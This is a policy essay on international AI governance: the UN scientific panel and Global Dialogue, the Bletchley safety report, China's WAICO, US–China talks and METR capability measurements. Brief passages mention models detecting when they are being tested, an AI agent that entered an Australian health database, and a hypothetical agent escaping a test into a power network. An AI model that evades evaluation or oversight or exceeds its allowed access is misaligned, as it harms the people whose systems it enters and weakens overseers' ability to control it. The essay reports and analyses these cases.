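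A strict needs-first sequence would have begun with this step. If it succeeds on schedule, governments will have their first agreed list of priorities almost four years after the advisory body started work. The consultants have less than a year, and the resolution does not specify how governments will decide that they have agreed. If they insist on consensus, the least willing state will limit what they can agree on, as one state did for "enhanced cooperation" on the internet, a similarly vague phrase. If they vote, they can adopt a stronger text, but only the states that voted for it will share its understandings.

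In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed six results that a productive process might achieve over the first two Dialogues, including a framework for evaluating frontier models, a mechanism to make regulations compatible and a paper on institutional options. The Center's staff thought these would take several years and warned against two days of scripted national statements. Since the first Dialogue adopted no text, all of the formal work remains for the second. The capacity network covers part of one of the six results. The options paper is the only one that would make governments discuss institutional form, and work on it could go ahead while they argue about priorities.

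Participants in the Brookings discussion disagreed about how much Geneva had achieved. Several took an optimistic view because the panel had taken the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building into safety and governments from poorer countries had their first real chance to influence its direction. Others thought the talk too abstract and the way forward unclear, with the UN's leadership about to change. They doubted that the Assembly would produce much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific.

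### Is the panel independent, and of whom?

Some critics think the panel is too far removed from governments to influence them, and others are not convinced that it is independent enough.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the first concern in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments listen to a scientific body when they feel that it responds to them, while scientists need the freedom to report unwelcome findings. The climate and biodiversity panels try to meet both needs through a plenary, a meeting of all member states that helps choose the questions and approves the summaries. This slows their work, so the climate panel reports every six or seven years and the biodiversity panel every three. In the 2025 talks, developing countries wanted a limited channel through which governments could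 give the AI panel guidance. Oweke recalls that richer countries fervently opposed any such channel.

During those talks, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise that would let an advisory council review the panel's annual report. Governments did not adopt it, created no plenary, and did not agree on how the panel would get its rules of procedure. Oweke thinks they settled for a vague resolution because it was politically expedient. After the February vote, the British representative urged the 40 members to agree on how to write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed.

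A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that these rules were still missing. The report named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and it contained no declarations of the members' individual interests. Resolution 79/325 requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but not to the public. Oweke counts four members whose main employer is a large American technology company. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture.

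Their more interesting objections are to the report's content. They think it gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, in line with the research interests of the panel's best-known members, and does not explain this choice. They also point out that the panel warns against relying on developers to assess their own systems, but relies on developers' figures for its claims about capability. Dignum, who served on the advisory body that recommended the panel, has some standing to criticize it.

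The co-chairs answer by pointing to the breadth of the membership. Ressa told reporters that people from 37 countries had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusion, and that the differences between nations had not been the hardest part. She described the report as the floor of their concern, "the minimum we all agree on". That makes a bias towards alarm less likely, since 40 people looking for common ground will drop claims that any of them finds extreme. But her description doesn't fit well with a line that Tucker and colleagues quote from the report, "no member endorses every point", because every member could endorse a report made up only of points they all accepted. Readers can't tell whether a finding has the support of all 40 members or of 25, which would matter to a minister who wanted to act on it.

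An innocent explanation is that the panel first met only on 3 March and wrote the report in about six weeks. The report is also preliminary, and the panel's mandate is to record disagreements as well as consensus. The panel could answer much of the criticism by publishing its members' interests and its threshold for a finding, and it could do both before May without asking any government. Who employs the staff is a harder question. Tucker and colleagues place the secretariat in the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policies to promote. Oweke says governments had not wanted that office to run it.

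None of these remedies would address Oweke's concern, because governments could still feel free to ignore a fully transparent panel's reports if they had no hand in them. But the IPCC's experience suggests that giving governments a say over the reports is riskier for a subject that changes this fast. Governments in the IPCC have used that say to argue about dates for almost three years. The AI panel published its first assessment less than five months after its members took office, which would have been impossible with a plenary.

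In practice, the line between evidence and advice is also less strict than the mandate suggests. In September, Bengio urged the Security Council to adopt common incident reporting, which he could not have recommended in the panel's report. A scientist known to every government can make such a recommendation elsewhere and support it with the panel's evidence.

### The record on the five tests

The UN has quickly produced a body to assess AI, but it does not yet have one to act on the findings. The IPCC needed about three years from the decision to create it to its first report, and the biodiversity platform needed four from its founding to its first assessment. The AI panel took ten months, although its report was a much smaller undertaking. It had earlier bodies to copy and a deadline to meet, and no government could hold up the text. Governments will not formally discuss priorities until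 2027, and nobody has set a date for discussing what should follow.

It is too early to say much about how long the two bodies will last. The panel has already survived opposition from the largest AI power. The September 2027 review could end either body or make both more secure, and a majority would be enough for either outcome. Funding is the weaker point. Both bodies depend on existing UN budgets and voluntary contributions, and few donors have given so far, so they could decline without anyone voting against them.

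The UN scores as low as the Internet Governance Forum on authority. The resolution only encourages the UN's own agencies to take account of what the panel and the Dialogue produce, and nobody has to reply to the panel's findings.

Participation is broad, but the United States, which has the most AI computing power, takes only a limited part. By the panel's figures, it has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. China voted for the panel and urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The United States voted against the panel but later sent an adviser to Geneva, and two Americans sit on the panel as individuals. This is better than absence, but it would be a mistake to read attendance as a step towards accepting limits, because the US government has said that the forum should not exist.

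The panel's mandate does cover severe risks outside the military. Its members reported that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm from more capable systems, and they described the evidence dilemma that governments face. The military exclusion leaves a real gap, since a state's loss of control over an AI system in its armed forces would fall outside the remit of both bodies. The larger weakness is that, two months after the panel presented loss of control to 163 delegations, the co-chairs could not list it among the points on which those delegations were beginning to agree.

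## What has happened where states built AI bodies without wide agreement first?

Governments still had not ranked their priorities by the first Global Dialogue, almost three years after the UN founded its advisory group. Meanwhile, some went ahead in smaller groups. Britain commissioned a scientific report on AI risk and started a series of summits. China founded an organisation in Shanghai, and the United States and China agreed to talk directly about AI incidents. In each case, a few governments chose the task and then invited others, so they needed agreement only from those who took part.

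### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

At the AI Safety Summit it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned a report on what scientists knew about the risks of advanced AI, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN panel, led the work and presented an interim version at the next summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. The interim version took six months, compared with 21 months from the Global Digital Compact to the UN panel's first report.

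*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how Britain set the report's procedures itself and gave the chair full control of the text. The report's writers covered only general-purpose AI, left out its benefits and relied on published sources. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on drafts and record disagreements, but none could hold up publication. The Irish representative called the tone "excessively negative" in a brief dissent. In the IPCC, a government with the same complaint could have argued over the wording until the others changed it or gave up.

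Moving quickly meant that only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. Pouget and colleagues warned that governments more worried about missing out on AI than about its dangers might not act on a report that covered only the dangers. They wanted governments to help write a slow, broad assessment at the UN, as they do in the IPCC, and independent scientists to write a quick annual one on advanced AI. They advised against a UN report written by scientists alone, because it might dilute the treatment of risk without winning governments over.

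In 2025 the UN chose roughly the design they had advised against. They feared it would dilute attention to catastrophic risk, but that has not happened so far, since critics of the UN panel's first report complained that it gave catastrophic risk too much space. Their doubt about winning governments over looks better founded.

The report has outlasted the one-year mandate Britain initially gave it. Bengio's team published the first full edition, as the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The United States reportedly declined to back the 2026 edition but had no way to stop its publication.

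The report has also had some influence outside the group that commissioned it. Tanner and colleagues record that specialists at the Brookings discussion in July 2026 saw opinion on AI risks converging, partly because the safety report and the UN panel's report cover many of the same issues. The specialists also noted that the safety report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law and guide tracking work there. China had supported the Bletchley process but had no obligation to adopt its vocabulary. Chinese regulators might have arrived at similar categories on their own, so this is only suggestive evidence of the report's influence.

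### The institutes and the wider summits

The summits also linked national AI safety institutes, government teams that test advanced models. Governments agreed on the idea in Seoul, and ten members held their first meeting in San Francisco six months later. Pouget and colleagues, writing between those two meetings, considered the network a logical future host for the report but worried about its institutional uncertainties. That worry proved justified in 2025, when Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By the end of that year, the members had also dropped "safety" from the network's name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

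The technical work continued after the political mood changed, and members have run several joint tests of models, including AI agents. But the network has no treaty and cannot make a company hand over a model, so each member depends on the access it has at home, which in the United States is voluntary. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and it ruled out any licensing requirement. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and left CAISI's parent agency with a consultative role. It is unclear whether the new framework will include CAISI's testing.

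The summits changed more than the network did. The Bletchley Park summit focused on AI safety, the Paris summit in February 2025 on "AI Action", and the New Delhi summit a year later on "AI Impact". As many countries without frontier developers joined, the agenda moved towards investment and access to the technology.

Broadening the agenda did not lead to wider agreement. Tsinghua University noted that the United States and the United Kingdom did not join the Paris declaration. In New Delhi, dozens of governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration. The United States could endorse it even though Michael Kratsios, an American official, rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, because the declaration required nothing of his government.

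The report avoided the same drift because its remit and chair did not depend on who attended each summit. The summits have no charter or secretariat, and each host sets the agenda. This supports one part of the case for founding early, which is that a small group can protect a narrow task from later political changes if it defines the task at the start and gives someone the authority to carry it out.

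### China's organisation in Shanghai

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. He warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, that AI could become a "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. No government had formally announced before the signing that it would join, Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*.

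Besides China, the founders were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, and ten African and twelve Asian countries. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia. By November, Xinhua counted 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership.

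The founders set up an independent intergovernmental organisation, which Caixin Global (2026) places outside the UN system. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", in the words of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xinhua listed three areas of work:

- helping developing countries to build AI capacity, through training, technical cooperation and joint research;
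- matching countries that need AI tools with those that can supply them, and encouraging open-source development;
- supporting the UN's role, including the Global Digital Compact.

According to the same Xinhua report, members remain free to cooperate with anyone else, and membership will put no "unnecessary" restrictions on their AI development. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a grouping of communications authorities in former Soviet states, adds that the organisation's main functions include harmonising technical standards and making systems work together. None of these provisions and functions involves laboratory inspections or mandatory incident reporting.

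Chinese officials do address severe AI risks, but outside WAICO. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), issued at the Shanghai conference, called for leading companies to develop frontier models prudently, for clear limits on what AI agents may decide, and for global crisis-management mechanisms against misuse by terrorists and criminals. But it described WAICO's purpose as bridging the AI divide and helping the Global South develop faster. The founders could have given WAICO a crisis-management role that same week if they had wanted it to have one.

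China's case for acting first is based on speed and representation. A commentary in China's *Economic Daily* argued that cooperation cannot wait, because technology is advancing daily while governance lags, and because developing countries have far too small a part in governance. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, gave some support to the point about representation when he told the Shanghai conference, "Every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

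Governments put capacity-building first when the UN consulted them, so there is demand for what WAICO offers. In that sense its founders did agree on a need, but they did not try to agree on it with governments that worry more about the most capable systems.

The specialists at the Brookings discussion said the event had no Western participants, few African ones and few high-level signatories, and thought it was more about optics than clear commitments. They were wrong about Africa, since Stan counted ten African countries among the original 29, and Togo, Sudan and Tanzania signed the week after the discussion. They were partly right about rank. Deputy prime ministers signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, but diplomats posted in Beijing signed for six of the eight countries that joined at the end of July.

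The critics have a stronger case on commitments. Caixin Global reports that China promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, along with regional cooperation centres and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. That is seven or eight places a year for each of some 130 developing countries. These were also China's own offers, which it could have made without founding a new body. Participants at Brookings thought that China had done more to build capacity abroad by releasing open-source models than by making diplomatic promises.

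The organisation has not started work either. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, making China the first member to ratify. The *Economic Daily* presented this as proof of urgency, but a host government's approval of its own proposal is weak evidence of how keen the other members are. On 9 November, China's foreign ministry said it was still preparing to put WAICO into operation. The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month, the Russian state news site Vesti reported.

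China and its partners did not get a working body any sooner by founding one before there was wide agreement. They took just under a year to get from a speech to a signed text. The 193 states at the UN took eleven months to settle the terms of reference for their panel and Dialogue. The panel could start work soon afterwards because the General Assembly can create a body by resolution, while a new treaty organisation has to wait for national approvals.

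### Washington and Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that the United States and China would hold direct talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

The two governments started again in 2026. After a summit in September, Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, and Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI…*, report what each side said afterwards:

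| Point | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Trump's remarks, with no details |
| AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary; in no written statement released after the talks |

China's phrase is in its official account, but it is broad enough for any government to accept. Bessent's version is more specific and would matter far more, because the UN's panel and Dialogue may not deal with military AI. It is also the least documented point. Without an agreed text, neither side can show what the other accepted, and a later administration could truthfully say that it had found no such promise. However, leaders may say things to each other that their lawyers would not let them sign, and an informal understanding can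 be a first step towards a written one.

An incident channel can be useful even when states agree on very little. Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory breaks out of a test and gets into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether this was an attack. If they could reach an American counterpart who knew about the test, they might avoid retaliating for an accident. The UN's directory of contacts for cyber incidents serves much the same purpose.

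How useful a channel is depends on whether the two governments are required to report incidents or only allowed to. A government whose company had caused an incident would often prefer to say nothing, particularly if the other government had not yet noticed. The specialists at Brookings, who met before the September summit, suggested starting with narrower subjects, such as incidents involving open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) and reports of AI risks to the financial system. In both cases, either country could be harmed if the other failed to report.

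### What small groups gained

| Test | Safety report and institute network | WAICO | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a working body | Six months to an interim report; six more to the network's first meeting | Just under a year to a signed agreement; still in preparation in November 2026 | Announced in September 2026; leaders discussed AI again in November |
| Durability | Two full editions so far; the institutes and network changed their names | Has a treaty; China and Russia approved it in November 2026 | Depends on two leaders; the earlier talks stopped after one round |
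| Authority | Advice and voluntary testing | Training, cooperation and shared standards | Talks and a way to share news of incidents |
| Leading AI states | Both backed the first report; the US is in the network and China is not | China is in, the US is not | Both |
| Severe risks | The main subject | Not among its tasks; its stated aims cover safety only in general terms | Incidents and, by the American account, military decisions |

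The safety report clearly succeeded on speed, though writing one document is a smaller job than setting up an organisation. The bilateral talks are the only one of the three arrangements that both leading AI states have reason to treat as their own. All three have about as little authority as the UN, since none can make a developer do anything.

Small groups avoid Underdal's law by leaving out reluctant governments, which works when the remaining governments can do the job alone. A few dozen countries can pay for a scientific assessment, and China can train engineers without other countries' agreement. But countries where companies build frontier models can defeat restrictions on those models by not joining.

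### Do early bodies lead to wider agreement?

Bengio brought to the UN panel his experience of chairing a fast international assessment, and the panel's experts could start from evidence his earlier team had sorted. That probably helped them publish within months of taking office. But the summits shouldn't be credited with the panel's existence, since the UN's advisory group was proposing regular scientific reviews within weeks of the Bletchley summit, before Bengio's team had written anything.

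Several participants at Brookings worried that WAICO and an American initiative called Pax Silica could together encourage governments to see AI governance as a choice between Washington and Beijing. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals among friendly countries. By June 2026 its non-binding declaration had 24 signatories, including Germany and the EU.

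The membership lists suggest looser alignments. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, and its president offered to host WAICO's office for Central Asia. Governments seem to want similar access to AI from both groups. Cambodia's prime minister asked in Shanghai for broader access to advanced models and computing power. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. A country seeking access has good reason to join every group that might provide it. The danger is that the two sponsors could compete for members by attaching fewer safety conditions to what they offer.

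WAICO did not create the division either. The White House had rejected global governance of AI five months before the signing in Shanghai, and the United States had voted against the UN panel, which China supported. The Shanghai chair's statement backed the UN panel and Dialogue, and WAICO is open to any state.

An organisation founded early can still make a split harder to repair, most likely in technical standards. The Brookings participants thought that the United States and China might diverge on standards for AI agents. If Indonesia adopted a WAICO test for agents while Germany adopted one worked out with Washington, a developer could pass both at some expense, but regulators could not easily compare the results. After five years, companies on each side would have paid to comply with their side's test, and officials would have reason to defend it. Overlapping scientific reports do much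 less harm, because a minister can read both. Founding a scientific assessment early is therefore less risky than founding a standards body early.

A deal between the two leading powers could also become the basis for a wider one. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments won changes before the treaty opened for signature in 1968, including a stronger promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament. These governments had a text to bargain over because the two powers had already settled most of it. Washington and Beijing have not yet published a text on AI that others could start from.

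## How fast does AI change compared with these processes?

Waiting for a text from Washington and Beijing, or for the UN's first list of priorities, will do little harm if AI in 2028 is much like AI in 2026, but far more if AI agents are by then doing work that nobody had in mind when the talks began. People who think governance is too slow often cite a figure about software tasks that is easy to misread.

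### What doubles every few months

In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that the length of "certain software tasks" that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The figure goes back to METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, worked it out in four steps:

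1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as spotting which of four files is a script, and the longest took up to 30 hours. A computer could score every answer.
2. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and averaged the successful attempts. For 21 tasks they had to estimate the time.
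3. They had each AI model attempt each task about eight times.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve that links its chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The point where the chance is 50% is the model's "time horizon".

If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the model's horizon, the fitted chance of success is σ(β(log h − log t)). The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance is one half.

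The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Over the whole period it doubled every 207 days, or just under seven months. For 2024 models alone it doubled every 143 days, although that estimate rests on very few models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the faster pace from October 2024. The panel reprinted Epoch's chart, in which the doubling time drops from 6.6 months to 4.6, so the panel's range of four to seven months probably combines the older and newer rates.

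METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to self-contained tasks that a newcomer to the project could finish in two hours. It doesn't mean that a model can work alone for that long or do any two-hour job. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were four to six times shorter when they required 80% reliability.

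These limits tend to disappear as people repeat the figure. The panel kept the word "software", but *AI explained*, the United Nations' plain-language guide to the panel's report, says that the complexity of the tasks AI agents can complete has doubled every few months.

### Thirty-three months in doublings

The UN's advisory body began work in October 2023, and the first Global Dialogue met 33 months later, in July 2026. If AI time horizons double every seven months, they would grow about 26-fold over that period (about 4.7 doublings). If they double every four months, they would grow about 300-fold (about 8.2 doublings).

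| Interval | Months | Growth, doubling every seven months | Growth, doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Global Dialogue to the second | 10 | 2.7 times | 5.7 times |
| Writing the terms of reference for the UN panel and Dialogue | 11 | 3 times | 7 times |
| IPCC's seventh cycle, from electing officers to the authors' first meeting | 29 | 18 times | 150 times |
| UN advisory body to first Dialogue | 33 | 26 times | 300 times |
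| Biodiversity platform, from first call to founding text | 87 | 5,500 times | 3.5 million times |

The last row shows why this is only an illustration. Growth of 3.5 million times would turn a four-minute task into more than a century of full-time work, and it is hard to say what such a task would be. No trend of this kind can continue unchanged for seven years.

So far, METR's measurements favour the faster rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at four minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in 35 months, or a doubling every 4.7 months. The time horizon for Opus 4.6 could be between 5.3 and 66 hours, so the doubling time could be between 3.5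 and 5.5 months.

A factor of 180 does not mean that the newer model is 180 times better at anything. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a model needs much less improvement to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. They don't dispute the exponential growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar conclusion after allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

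Nguyen and Fithian mention a comparison between METR's time-horizon plot and the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that gave climate policy a common reference point. They point out that carbon dioxide is a physical quantity, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that others can dispute and improve. A government that dislikes the AI trend will find it easier to question than the climate record.

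The rate of AI progress has also varied. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Another change in method could speed progress up again, and a shortage of chips or data could slow it.

Two other tests cover shorter periods, both after the General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index that October. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

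The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, the month the panel first met. People could solve all of its environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, ARC Prize had verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The freelance results matter because METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, but were improving on them at a similar rate. The index suggests this improvement extends to paid work, though the best agent still falls short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

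### The evidence dilemma

The panel's members say the evidence dilemma arises because evidence about AI lags behind the technology. They call the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

One reason for the lag is that tests become too easy as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best models' scores rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, they rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. When every leading model scores near the top, researchers can no longer use the test to see which is more capable. Models may also have memorised published answers, and some can detect when researchers are testing them. Developers design most safety evaluations of their own models, and governments mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

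In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Two months later, the panel gave governments a doubling rate taken from a test that could no longer reliably measure the newest models. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports the new results and says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

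Even a fast scientific report can be out of date when it is published. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report projected that AI would complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 if the seven-month doubling continued. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 that month was already about 12 hours at 50% reliability. The usual ratio between the 50% and 80% estimates would put it at two or three hours at 80% reliability, which is still close to the projection for 2027. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, written by members of the report's team and published in Transformer, explains the difficulty of keeping the report current.

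Some of the evidence also stays inside companies. In November METR estimated that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Globaia, which summarised the study, writes that METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The UN panel assesses existing research, so it could not check this estimate, although few findings would matter more to a government deciding how long it can safely wait.

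### Two events of 2026

In April 2026 developers began giving selected organisations early access to AI models that could find security flaws in software. The best known was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The panel reports that within weeks such models had found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The developers did not release the models to the public because attackers could have used them to find flaws too.

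At the time, the UN was in the last month of collecting written views for the Geneva Dialogue. The companies decided who would get the new tools, and no international body was responsible for asking whether a hospital system in Kenya should be included. The panel's scientists responded in only about three months, describing the case in their July report. Governments could discuss it in Geneva, but the Dialogue had no power to make decisions.

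An OpenAI agent got into an Australian health database in June 2026, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported in November. Delegates to the Dialogue met in Geneva between June and September and, as far as anyone has disclosed, discussed AI safety without knowing about a case that would have helped show why incident reporting matters. Australia's prime minister later called the direct effects minor. Holding the Dialogue a year earlier would not have revealed the case any sooner, but requiring developers to tell the affected government might have.

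The Mythos case required a judgement about which organisations to trust with a new and dangerous ability, and governments could not have settled that in advance. The Australian case required only a phone call to report a break-in. A rule requiring developers to make such reports would have been as sensible in 2023 as in 2026, regardless of what models could do.

### Does fast progress make a new body urgent?

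At the launch of the Independent Scientific Panel's report, António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). He argued that governments and citizens would lose their say over the results if AI kept developing faster than common rules. His argument concerns influence as well as danger, and it is strongest for governments that host no frontier developer, since those that do can still pass domestic laws.

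But rapid growth in capability does not show that risk is growing at the same rate, because risk also depends on who can use a system, what they want to do with it, and how well others can defend themselves. The Firefox figures measure a fast-growing capability that has so far mostly made a browser safer. Economic effects have been uneven. The panel cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, but also Danish data showing almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, as factories did with electric motors.

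That delay protects people from some harms much better than from others. An employer has to redesign its work before AI can replace many staff, but neither a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers nor an AI agent that escapes from a test has to wait for the economy to adjust. Slow adoption is therefore a fair reason to take more time over rules on jobs, but a poor one for delaying rules on misuse or loss of control. The panel's members think AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but they say the extent of the risk is poorly understood.

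National rules may also arrive first. Providers of high-risk systems on the European market will have to report serious incidents. The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so two governments could regulate most frontier development without a treaty. So far, however, the panel has found a patchwork of more than 40 types of governance instrument, mostly at company level, and says that few of them measure whether they work. European law would not have helped Australia, either, because it does not require companies to notify the Australian government.

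A body founded in a hurry could also regulate the wrong thing. Suppose governments had set up an inspectorate in October 2023 and told it to examine every model that scored above 70% on GPQA. The best models then scored 36%, so the threshold would have seemed sensible. By 2026 the best models scored around 95%, and the inspectors would have been examining models that nobody considered especially dangerous. They might also have written their procedures for chatbots just before developers turned to agents that act on their own. The panel's members warn that institutions built to oversee static models do not fit such agents.

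Agreeing on needs first does not avoid this problem, since a definition from 2023 would have become just as outdated. The advisory body's 2023 list of functions has lasted better because governments still need someone to report incidents and verify what developers say, and neither task depends on a particular test score.

### Disagreement about timelines

Experts disagree widely about how fast AI will advance. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI website, noted that estimates of when AI will reach particular levels of performance can differ by decades or even centuries. At the time, some people in the industry expected human-level AI within about three years. More recently, Nguyen and Fithian contrasted *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, with *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor.

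Both camps can cite the November update to METR's measure. It showed that rapid growth had continued on tasks whose answers a computer can check. But METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, told reporters he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. AI may spread through the economy much as earlier technologies did if models' judgement improves slowly, but forecasts that look extreme today may prove about right if it improves as fast as their software skills have.

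Recent forecasts by people close to the measurements have tended to be too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon for AI on software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March Cotra thought the software forecasts were "much too conservative". This is only one forecaster and one skill, but it is a reason not to assume that AI will progress more slowly than forecast.

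The disagreement matters less for some decisions than it might seem. Kwa and colleagues estimated that AI would be able to do month-long software tasks around mid-2029, with a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031, or possibly in 2027 if the faster trend continued. Suppose governments agree at the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact that they need a body to verify developers' claims. If it takes three years to build, as the advisory body thought such work might, it will start in September 2030, more than a year after the central estimate and about three years after the fast one. A scientific panel or an incident-reporting system could be ready before mid-2029, but only if governments do not spend another two years on its terms of reference.

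## Can agreement on needs and institutional design proceed together?

Governments could save some of those two years by drafting terms of reference while they still disagree about priorities. They already work this way to some extent. The Center on International Cooperation observed that in September 2026 efforts by groups of like-minded states, the narrow US–China deal on AI incidents and the UN's universal talks were all proceeding at once. Nobody was coordinating the three, but several researchers and officials have proposed ways to run such work in parallel deliberately.

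### Agreeing on one part at a time

Negotiations take longer when states must settle every issue before signing an agreement. A framework convention avoids this delay by letting states leave difficult subjects to later protocols, as they did for ozone. But states may stop after the convention, because governments get most of the public credit for signing the general promise, and the protocols that would require sacrifices may have no deadline.

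The UN AI Advisory Body's final report, published in September 2024, suggested a modest way to combine the two, limited to the data that companies use to train AI. States would agree on principles and definitions, then add model contracts and technical arrangements one by one, as protocols. The protocols would not have to be binding, so parliaments would not need to ratify them. That would save time, but a company could ignore a model contract it disliked.

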